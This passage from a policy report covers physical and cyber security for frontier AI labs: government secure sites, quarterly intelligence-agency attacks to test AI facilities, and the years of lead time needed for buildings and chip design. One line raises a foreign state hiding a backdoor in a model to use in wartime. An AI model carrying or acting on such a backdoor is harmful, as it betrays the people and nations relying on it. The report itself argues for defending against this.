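3. One of the two leads the construction of full-scale sites, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it does its national laboratories.

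The pilot sites are the most relevant to internal research. Nevo would use them to test equipment, train staff and run government work. In an emergency, a laboratory that discovered a model was dangerous only after training it could also move the model there while waiting for a secure site of its own. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against states. RAND's later design for sites with fixed software would suit the pilot stage, but it doesn't solve that problem for a laboratory that trains new models.

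Nevo also wants the government to provide help that no laboratory can arrange by itself. It would release some of its anti-tampering technology, help screen staff, and have the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter to find their weaknesses. The attacks would include physical break-ins and use previously unknown software flaws. These tests could be useful long before anyone finishes a new building, and would give much better evidence than a SOC 2 report about whether a partner's data hall can keep out state attackers.

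Others want the government to take more responsibility without proposing that it build the sites. ARI (2026), an American AI policy group, wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, share information with companies and pay for more security research. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of frontier laboratories is a national security responsibility, not "a private business decision". On that view, Anthropic or OpenAI should not decide alone how many partner sites hold a model that does AI research. The SL5 Task Force takes a more cooperative approach and seeks research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

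*Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes a federal programme to speed up the construction of AI data centres in particular regions. The main objection to strict security is that a laboratory that pays for it alone may fall behind its rivals. The programme would offset some of that disadvantage by offering faster permits and power in return for better security.

Some critics oppose any new rules. War on the Rocks (2025) summarises their argument that companies need no heavy regulation because they already want to keep their models from China and avoid disasters. Nevo replies that a company bears only part of the harm. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model and saves it for a war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. This is a good argument for public money, though it applies less to theft of weights, because a laboratory whose weights are stolen could lose its lead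 over competitors.

To avoid slowing research, Nevo suggests building the option of SL5 without using it straight away. A shielded building with ordinary working rules inside need not slow anyone down. But secure capacity is expensive. Amazon's government plan works out at up to $38 billion per gigawatt, and somebody has to pay before knowing whether the capacity is needed. Research would still slow down when the laboratory turned the rules on, which may be just when competition is most intense. A government could reduce the pressure by requiring all American laboratories to switch together, but foreign competitors could carry on as before.

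### Why work has to start years before the switch

The SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5 an option in 2028 or 2029. A laboratory could then activate it within six months, or in three to six months according to the group's mission statement. That would be enough time to cut network connections, move the weights and put new working rules into effect. The first version of the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, because six months is too short for work such as construction or chip redesign.

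Suppose a laboratory wants a new site ready in December 2028 and needs six months to install and test the electrical equipment, which therefore has to arrive by June 2028. The laboratory would have to order the equipment by June 2026 if the lead time is 24 months, or by December 2025 if it is 30 months. If it ordered in December 2026, the site would be ready between June and December 2029, at the very end of the Task Force's window or just past it.

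A missed chip deadline may be even harder to recover from than a construction delay. Security features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the chip company sends the final design to the factory. A laboratory that misses a tapeout has to wait for the next generation of chips, whereas money and overtime can sometimes get a late building back on schedule. If volume deliveries begin a year after tapeout, chips for a site that opens in mid-2028 need a finished design by mid-2027, and the laboratory has to agree on the features with the chip company well before that.

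Companies are now building the data centres that will hold the models of 2028. IAPS judges that current AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. A laboratory could still avoid some of the delay by choosing one or two buildings from its existing contracts now and paying for shielding, separate power equipment and room for guarded entrances. This would save perhaps two years if the laboratory later needs SL5, but would waste some money if it never activates SL5.

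The table compares the four arrangements. The times are rough estimates and assume that the laboratory has not already prepared.

| Arrangement | Capacity gained | Copies of the strongest model added | Who gets access | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other work moves to partner clouds | Up to about half the site, if experiments can move | None while the model stays internal | Nobody new | Months; longer for experiments that need a closed site |
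| Second enclave, supplied by courier | Up to a whole site, mainly for finished models | One | More of the laboratory's own cleared staff | Two to three years |
| Closed hall at a partner | About 23,000 chips per 50 MW | One, or none if it is the only enclave | Cleared laboratory staff and escorted technicians | One to two years |
| Classified government region | A share of 100,000 planned GPUs, perhaps more later | At least one | Cleared laboratory and cloud staff, possibly the government | Regions exist, but entry and capacity could take years |
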